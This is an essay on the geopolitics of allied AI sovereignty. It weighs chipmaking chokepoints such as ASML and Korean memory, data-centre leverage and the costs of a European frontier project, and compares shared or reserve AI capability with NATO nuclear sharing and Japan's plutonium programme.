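The Dutch company ASML is the obvious test of whether an ally could resist by restricting supplies, because no other company can make the most advanced chipmaking machines. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, argues that this monopoly has given the Netherlands almost no leverage and has instead attracted American pressure. He attributes this to American "escalation dominance", meaning that if the Dutch restrict sales of the machines, the United States can retaliate in finance, trade or defence,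 where the Dutch are much weaker.

Events in 2026 mostly support him. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to copy American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that if they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. The Dutch lobbied against the bill for months. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* treats their decision to send a trade delegation instead of applying pressure as a sign that the United States holds the leverage.

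The Dutch position hardened in late November. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the country "will not be dictated to". *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a Reuters report that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission and would consider countermeasures if the bill passed. But even then he was defending ASML's right to sell. Persuading the Dutch to stop sales, at great cost to their most valuable company, would be much harder.

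ASML also sells almost entirely outside Europe. In 2026 the company said it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe that year, according to DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*. To hurt Nvidia, the Netherlands would have to stop deliveries to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, even though neither TSMC nor Taiwan had done anything to the project. Refusing new machines would do little for a year or more, because TSMC's factories would keep running on the ones they already had, but stopping repairs and spare parts would hurt sooner.

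Washington could retaliate in kind. Dubach (2026), in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, notes that ASML's machines contain American technology, which lets the United States restrict where they go. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. If each side withheld its parts, neither could build a complete machine.

A deeper problem with the shield is that the project would need the same chips as its American competitors. If the coalition slowed production in Taiwan, it would have fewer chips to buy even after Washington gave in. That shortage would do less damage late in the project, when the coalition already had most of its chips, but so would an American ban.

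### Memory and chipmaking

South Korea could hurt the United States faster than the Netherlands could by cutting off exports. A chip factory can run for years on the Dutch lithography machines it already has, but every advanced AI chip needs new stacks of very fast memory. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory. Micron, an American company, also makes it but could not quickly replace both Korean suppliers.

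Taiwan would have even more leverage, since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips there. But neither Taiwan nor South Korea belongs to Leicht's founding coalition, and both depend on American forces to help deter armed neighbours. Washington used that dependence to get both to give up plutonium work in the 1970s. They would run a similar risk if they used their leverage to help a European-led project, which might not even give them equal access to the resulting model.

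The countries whose leverage would work fastest are therefore the least free to use it. guywj suggests that the allies pool their strengths before trying to build a model. His list of strengths, borrowed from Judith Dada in *The Economist*, includes Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and German industrial data. The coalition would first use this joint leverage to demand access to American models, and would consider the $500 billion project only if that failed. He admits that Washington could still draw members away one at a time, but the coalition would find out whether it could hold together before spending the money.

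This order seems sensible, although a failed attempt would show Washington which members gave way first and give it time to find other suppliers.

### Has a chokepoint threat ever worked?

China has shown that a country can resist US pressure. In 2025 it sharply cut exports of critical minerals, and EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025) concludes that this forced Washington to bargain over controls it had called non-negotiable. The United States might also back down if an ally restricted exports of lithography equipment.

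China made its decision as one government and did not rely on American troops, advantages that the coalition would lack. The EU's main legal tool for such a dispute, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, allows tariffs and other countermeasures. Steptoe's *The EU's upcoming tech sovereignty regulations could further disrupt US-EU trade negotiations* says these could include stopping ASML exports, but the EU has never used the instrument. Washington shut down Fable in an evening, but the Commission may take about four months to examine a case, and member states then have up to ten weeks to vote.

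*Europe's Trump Cards* (Sigl-Glöckner, 2026) disputes the view that Europe has little room for manoeuvre. It argues that American companies earn a lot abroad, so the United States would lose money by fighting its customers. It recommends making the instrument credible and including Britain in joint planning. This could plausibly deter a tariff, where both sides can calculate their losses. Deterrence would be harder if American officials had decided that an allied frontier model endangered national security, because they would accept larger losses to stop it.

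### Data centres and commercial ties

An ally can also gain leverage by hosting American AI data centres. Leicht argues that countries able to take 10 per cent of the world's AI-serving capacity offline could raise prices everywhere, much as oil exporters with small market shares have done. A host could also enforce contracts by shutting down a company's local data centre if the company stopped supplying its latest model.

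But Europe is far from that position. According to Dubach, the EU has 4.8 per cent of measured computing performance in AI clusters, compared with 74.5 per cent for the United States. Building more data centres would take years. Silicon Continent reports that American companies already hesitate to put their largest ones in Europe because they fear new taxes and rules. A single forced shutdown would confirm those fears, so the threat of a shutdown works best if nobody carries it out.

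Commercial ties offer an ally a gentler way to resist. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht recommended signing contracts with AI companies without involving Washington, so that the companies would lobby for their foreign customers. Nvidia's past success in opening the Chinese market shows that such lobbying can work, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that Washington will sometimes punish an AI company that defies it. An allied project would also compete with the companies, so OpenAI might fight hard for the right to sell to Germany but have no interest in helping Germany build a replacement.

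Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, argues that this approach deepens the dependence it is meant to reduce. Europe would offer American companies energy, permits and access to its factories in return for models that Washington could still withdraw. Her criticism is strongest where the Americans benefit first, as when a factory hands over production data that it can't take back. A government can at least stop supplying electricity.

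### The threat to side with China

Forethought advises middle powers against building their own frontier AI, because catching up looks too hard. It suggests they instead use their help against China to bargain with the United States. They would build secure data centres for American companies, invest in those companies once they listed on the stock market, and support American foreign policy. In return they would demand the same commercial access to AI as American customers and comparable access for their armed forces.

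The plan needs a credible alternative if Washington refuses. Forethought thinks China is the only one that makes sense, and that middle powers should be willing to sell China the chips and chipmaking equipment they now sell to the United States. The Dutch writer Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, proposes much the same sequence for Europe. Europe would withhold ASML's machines until it got access to American models, and talk to China if that failed.

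Later, allies might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its word. Forethought also wants them to insist that any superintelligent AI refuse to help one country crush another. It concedes that Americans might find such a permanent transfer of power to AI insane, and that outsiders would struggle to verify the arrangement. Allies would have to make both demands before the United States became too strong to need them.

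The Chinese option could have the largest effect, but allies are least likely to unite behind it. Japan fears China more than it fears losing access to a model, and Reiners describes the EU as becoming markedly tougher on China. The EU benefits from Chinese competition with American labs, which gives it a reason not to help Washington destroy China's AI industry, but supplying that industry with equipment would be a much bigger step. A European government could announce the change in a day, but Chinese factories would need years to install the equipment and learn to use it, and Washington could retaliate throughout. Allies also couldn't be sure of China as a supplier. Its 2025 limits on rare earths, a response to American trade measures, affected European companies too.

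Threatening to help China could easily backfire for an ally with its own frontier project. Washington might tolerate the project because it strengthens the American side, and the threat would remove that reason. In the simple rule for obstruction, the threat would raise p (the chance that the ally's policy would diverge) and lower B (the ally's help against the common rival). Forethought's plan is therefore better suited to securing access than to protecting a separate lab.

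### What happens if America rebuilds its supply chains?

The allies' leverage depends on things the United States can't yet make for itself. Washington already has a strong incentive to start making them, and it would have a stronger one if an ally used that leverage. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that restricting sales to China would only make Chinese competitors build their own tools faster. American companies would respond to a Dutch embargo in the same way, with more money and fewer restrictions than Chinese companies have.

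Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing allied supplies would cost the United States $300 billion today, and that new American plants would reduce that loss by a quarter each year. If Washington thought stopping the allied project was worth $150 billion, the threat of an allied embargo would still deter it after two years, when the loss would be $169 billion, but not after three, when it would be $127 billion. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch, so the threat could protect it until then. But a year later the threat would no longer work, and the project would still need American chips to keep up.

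The decline could be slower in practice. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, but the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) says that even when all the Arizona plants are working, they will be a generation behind the company's Taiwanese ones, because experience is harder to move than machinery. New American factories would also need ASML's machines. Zafar (2026), in *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*, reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects enormous demand from Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chipmaking project. So Dutch leverage could grow for some years while Taiwan's and South Korea's shrank.

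Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend looking for chokepoints in almost any scenario, and find them most valuable when AI progress is fast and the leaders' advantage is large. In that case, the United States would also have the most reason to replace its foreign suppliers, and might have better AI to help it do so. An ally that wanted to use its leverage to protect a project would have to start soon.

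### Would cost defeat the project anyway?

Washington may never need any of these tools. Leicht himself concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen", because finance ministries will not risk $500 billion on a technology they consider speculative. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) finds that mid-sized economies probably face "insurmountable barriers" to building frontier AI on their own.

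Money might not be enough even if governments found it. According to Silicon Continent, Meta is spending $125 billion on chips in 2026, as much as Leicht's whole project would spend in an average year. Meta has also offered researchers more than $100 million each, and it still has not caught up. Quaero, a rival to Google's search engine that France and Germany began in 2005, is a discouraging precedent. The two countries disagreed, Germany started a separate project, and both projects had ended by 2013. A second-best model also earns little (Mistral's reported revenue is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's), so governments would have to keep paying after the first four years.

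Building the best models also becomes 2 to 3.5 times as expensive each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At that rate, it would cost four to twelve times as much two years into Leicht's project as at the start.

These arguments are strong, but they apply mainly to a commercial project. Leicht compares his project to a warplane, which a government buys because it needs one, without expecting to earn the money back. European governments found comparable sums during the pandemic and the energy crisis of 2022. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power than American developers, so a project could get close despite being outspent. And if AI progress slowed, as Silicon Continent accepts it might, European companies could catch up for less.

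If American officials believed that cost would defeat the project, they would do best to leave it alone. Nvidia could sell it many billions of dollars' worth of chips, and its members would probably start to quarrel over the bill. A public ban might backfire by giving European leaders a better argument for funding the project than any they have now. American conditions on launching the Symphonie satellites gave France a similar argument when it was asking its partners to pay for the Ariane rocket.

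## Would a shared or reserve capability be easier to accept?

An ally that can't afford its own frontier lab, or fears a fight with Washington, could instead join a project led by the United States, buy guaranteed access to American models, or keep the means to build a model in an emergency. Washington would probably find any of these less alarming than a project like Leicht's Moonshot. Their value to the ally depends on who can veto the use of the technology, and on what the ally would still have after a serious quarrel with Washington. The United States and its allies faced similar questions over nuclear weapons.

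### A share in American weapons

In December 1957 NATO agreed to keep stocks of American nuclear warheads in Europe. Allied forces could train to deliver them, but the United States kept custody, and nobody could arm a weapon until the president released it. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) traces this control to the McMahon Act of 1946. The host country had to agree to the deployment but could not use the weapons by itself, and a dispute with the United States might leave it with aircraft but no nuclear weapons.

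The Multilateral Force, which American officials first proposed to NATO in December 1960, would have gone further, because allies would have jointly owned and crewed the ships and missiles. By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships, at a cost of $500 million a year, according to Time's *Multibafflement*. President Kennedy's guidelines included a committee that could fire the missiles only by unanimous vote, according to Kustnetsov, in *The Multilateral Force debates*. Each ally would therefore have helped pay for a force whose missiles it could veto firing but could not fire without every other member's consent.

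West Germany was interested partly because it hoped the voting rule would change. The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF* reported that its defence minister, von Hassel, talked openly of persuading Washington to give up any special veto once the force existed, and that the Germans expected to pay 40 per cent of the costs. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, feared the same change, predicting that West Germany would first try to replace unanimity with majority voting and so "eliminate the US veto". This prospect made the force unacceptable to the Soviet Union, which was much less worried about the existing arrangements, under which the Americans kept the warheads.

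The other allies could not agree on a design either. France objected that the force would strengthen American leadership of NATO. In January 1965, Britain proposed a different force built around British bombers and British and American submarines. Johnson concluded that no version would satisfy both the Germans and the British. Neither force was created, and the West German politician Franz Josef Strauss said the British proposal had defeated the original plan.

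NATO settled for consultation. In 1965 McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, proposed a committee where allied ministers could discuss nuclear strategy, and it led to the permanent Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. The group gave allies information and some influence over plans, but the United States kept its veto. The other members set it up without France, which had just left NATO's military command. In March 1968 Johnson also approved separate arrangements for consulting West Germany, according to the U.S. State Department. Moscow accepted nuclear sharing for almost half a century. Alberque notes that it first called the practice a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2014.

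### Japan's plutonium

Japan got something closer to a reserve capability. By early 1977 it had nearly finished a $200 million plant at Tokai to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States had encouraged this kind of work, but Jimmy Carter took office determined to discourage it. In February 1977 an American official told a Japanese diplomat that plutonium from ordinary power reactors could be used to make weapons, according to The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013).

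Carter had a partial veto because most of the fuel came from the United States, and an agreement required the two countries to decide jointly whether inspectors could reliably detect any diversion of it to weapons. Costello (2003) points out in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that American officials had no say over fuel from a British-supplied reactor at the same site. Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, called the plant a matter of "life and death" for a country that imported nearly all its oil. The American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, warned of lasting damage to the alliance.

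Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977), in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, described three ways to settle the dispute.

- Japan could run the plant as designed, with a limited amount of fuel, while inspectors tested better monitoring equipment. This would add about $15 million and up to six months' delay.
- Japan could start the plant as designed with about 70 tons of fuel, then experiment with a process that kept the plutonium mixed with uranium.
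- Japan could modify the plant first, so that it never produced pure plutonium.

The officials admitted that the third demand went far beyond what the existing agreement entitled Washington to ask, and that the Japanese public would see it as submission. Carter chose the second demand. The final agreement allowed Japan to process up to 99 tons and store the plutonium for an initial two years, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Japan also postponed a much larger plant and a plutonium fuel plant on which it had already spent $5 million.

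These limits covered quantities and dates, so Japanese engineers still learned to run the plant. The American veto then weakened. A 1978 law required Washington's approval each time Japan wanted to reprocess American-supplied fuel. Gerard Smith, Carter's nonproliferation ambassador, argued that these requests were harming relations with a close ally. Gerald Oplinger, a White House official, replied that new plants in Japan and Europe would produce hundreds of tons of surplus plutonium, and that Washington had more leverage than Smith admitted. Smith's view prevailed under Ronald Reagan, whose administration agreed in 1987 to give consent in advance. By 2017 Japan owned 48 tons of separated plutonium with no clear use, about 11 of them on its own territory, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018).

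Washington still had influence. The Obama administration pushed Japan to send several hundred kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium to the United States, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Security Deficiency*. In 2018 Japan promised to reduce its stockpile, reportedly under American and Chinese pressure. But if the alliance collapsed, Japan would have the plants, the engineers and several tons of plutonium at home. Washington would have to rely on Japan's treaty promises and its public's hatred of nuclear weapons.

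Japan's arrangement lasted partly because the plant was almost complete and had a plausible civilian purpose, and partly because American officials believed Japan would probably not use the option. A 1974 intelligence estimate judged that Japan could make weapons within a few years, but the CIA thought it highly unlikely to do so unless American protection collapsed and a serious new threat appeared. South Korea, which Washington trusted less, has asked why it can't do the same. Smith defended the unequal treatment, arguing that the only alternatives were to export nothing or to treat "Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany".

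### An allied project under American leadership

The AI proposal most like the Multilateral Force comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its democratic allies and the main AI companies would pool money to buy the next generation of chips, build a very large computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. If the pilot succeeded, they would repeat this with each new generation of chips. Eventually chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the project for a time, which would draw the remaining private and national efforts into it.

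Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions. Allies could object or leave, but the cluster would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect it. Belfield compares the project to the F-35 fighter, which several allies helped pay for in return for early access and some of the work.

Allies could use the finished model online, or licensed organisations in each country could hold a copy of its parameters. If an ally later quarrelled with Washington, its online access could end in minutes. A copy would keep working, much as Britain's Polaris missiles did, though the ally would have no way to replace it. Even a copy might be disabled if it ran on hardware like that described in Belfield's separate proposal for controlling chips, which slows down or stops unless an outside party keeps renewing its permission. Another design would start a training run only when every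 party had approved it cryptographically. Allies could then stop a run but not start one, the same limited veto that the Multilateral Force offered.

The project would require Washington to share access to its most valuable technology and trust foreigners with the secrets. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, the British physicist who passed American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. He rates an allied project above a purely American or a corporate one on safety, legitimacy and three other qualities, but below both on feasibility.

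An ally's main objection is that its freedom to leave loses value once it has paid. The machines would stay in America, and if the best chips went only to the project, a departing member might have nowhere to buy its own. Belfield replies that the United States would need allied chipmaking, talent and energy, and that allies could threaten to build a rival project with them. But he doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan could risk losing American protection.

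### Guaranteed imports and a fallback

Leicht would leave frontier development to American companies and make the supply of AI from them more dependable. Governments would sign long-term agreements with several developers, covering public services and the terms on which local businesses could buy access. He distinguishes three risks and proposes a different remedy for each.

An ally could guard against a supplier raising prices or offering a weaker product by building its software to switch models easily. A supplier might also ration access when computing power was scarce, as oil exporters restrict supply. But Leicht notes that, unlike with oil, "you can't stockpile AI capability", so the ally would need several providers and some data centres at home. To prepare for the worst risk, a complete cut-off, he suggests secure domestic facilities for the most sensitive work and a developer such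 as Mistral that several European allies could share as a fallback.

This would require Washington only to approve the sales and keep its word, and American companies would profit. Leicht thought a trade and technology agreement between Britain and the United States came closest to what he had in mind, but it had stalled by the time he wrote.

The companies would sign the contracts, but Washington would still hold the veto. The Bennett School (2025) points out that American export controls, cloud contracts and sanctions rules explicitly reserve the right to end access. Leicht expected Washington to cut off access completely only as a last resort, because doing so would damage American credibility. Two months later, officials ordered a complete cut-off over a flaw in a safeguard. A promise between governments would be harder to break than a company's contract, but trade agreements usually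 contain exceptions for national security.

Leicht warns governments not to force public bodies to buy an inferior fallback model, because the whole economy would suffer, but a company with few customers may not survive until the emergency. And if several countries relied on Mistral, France would gain part of the veto the United States now holds. A German minister might prefer that, but Germany would still depend on another country.

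### AI latency

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) take Japan as their model. They want Europe to import the best AI in normal times while keeping the skills and equipment to build a "good enough" replacement in a crisis. They call this AI latency. They propose starting with a coalition of willing countries because waiting for all of Europe to agree would take too long. Each member would need a national organisation with real expertise, such as Mistral in France or an enlarged AI Security Institute in Britain.

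A permanent lab would practise adapting and retraining the best open-weight models. Singapore's national programme already does this for South-East Asian languages. Members would share data and computing power, and train people in every stage of making a model. Government departments would buy some open-source software and rehearse switching suppliers. The coalition would also make a commitment modelled on NATO's promise of mutual defence and agree in advance what counted as an emergency, which might include a sudden export restriction.

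| Arrangement | Who can veto its use | What the ally keeps after a quarrel | What Washington must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO nuclear sharing | The American president | Aircraft without warheads | Allied ministers in nuclear planning |
| Multilateral Force, as proposed | Every member | A share in ships it can't use alone | Allied votes on firing |
| Japan's plutonium | Washington, for fuel it supplied | Plants, engineers and plutonium | An ally within a few years of a bomb |
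| Allied AI project | Washington | Perhaps a copy of the last model | Shared access and secrets |
| Guaranteed imports | Washington, except for the fallback | A weaker model | A promise to keep supplying |
| AI latency | The coalition, once it has its chips | Skills, computing power and adapted models | Chip sales to a possible competitor |

A latent capability requires little of Washington and would still leave the ally with something of its own. The main objection is that the capability might not be good enough when the ally needed it.

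### Could a reserve catch up?

Plutonium keeps for decades, and a bomb that would have deterred an invader in 1980 would still deter one now. An AI reserve would lose value much faster. If an emergency began when the best open-weight model was six months behind the frontier, and the coalition spent six months adapting it without making it more capable, the adapted model would be a year behind. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the gap would grow from 7 points to 14. If frontier progress doubled in speed during those six months, the gap would reach 21. The coalition could do better by switching to newer open-weight models as they appeared, but only if other developers, mostly Chinese, kept publishing them.

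Training a large model from scratch would be harder. Belfield thought in 2024 that frontier training runs could reach roughly 10^29 operations by 2030, a thousand times California's legal threshold. One of the EU's seven planned gigafactories, with 100,000 chips each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 32 years for such a run, and all seven together would need about four and a half years. Better chips and methods would shorten those times, but the leaders would have them too.

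Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to keep essential services running, and do not promise to match the leaders. A year-old model could probably still translate documents or answer questions about taxes, but armed forces need newer ones. Britain's most senior officer said in June 2026 that defence must update its assumptions about AI every six months (UK government, *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*). A reserve that took six months to activate might already be out of date for finding flaws in military software.

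A country can sometimes replace a supply after losing it. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). But those producers were trying to match chemicals that did not improve every few months.

The length of the cut-off also matters. The June directive lasted eighteen days, which was too short for any emergency training programme to help. Departments that had practised switching to another model could have responded the same afternoon, so the cheapest part of the latency plan might also be the part they used most. The larger reserve would matter in a dispute that lasted a year or more, if the members could agree that the emergency had begun, but a country that still had access to American models might hesitate to agree.

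### Would building a reserve provoke pressure?

American officials worried about West Germany's nuclear latency without finding a weapons programme, and they stopped South Korea from buying a plant like Japan's. A reserve can therefore alarm a patron before anyone activates it. A model that trails the best open-weight ones would give a patron less cause for alarm, since anyone could already download something better. Tinline (2026), in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that Britain can develop AI for defence without sacrificing its autonomy or its alliance with the United States, which seems right for a modest reserve.

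Some friction with Washington is still likely. The reserve might rely on Chinese models that Washington wants its allies to avoid, and a preference for open-source suppliers would take public contracts from American companies. A published plan that listed US export restrictions as an emergency might offend American officials, but it could also make them think harder before imposing any.

Chips are the more serious problem. If the coalition waited for an emergency to order them, Washington could refuse the export licences. If it bought hundreds of thousands in advance, American officials might reasonably suspect a frontier project, because the same data centre could serve either purpose. Using the chips for ordinary business and scientific work would give them a visible civilian purpose, as generating electricity did for Japan's plutonium.

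The coalition could also copy Japan's concessions by limiting the size of its training runs in normal times and letting American inspectors verify the limit. That would make the reserve easier to accept, but the coalition's engineers would get less practice with large models, so they would take longer to build one in an emergency.
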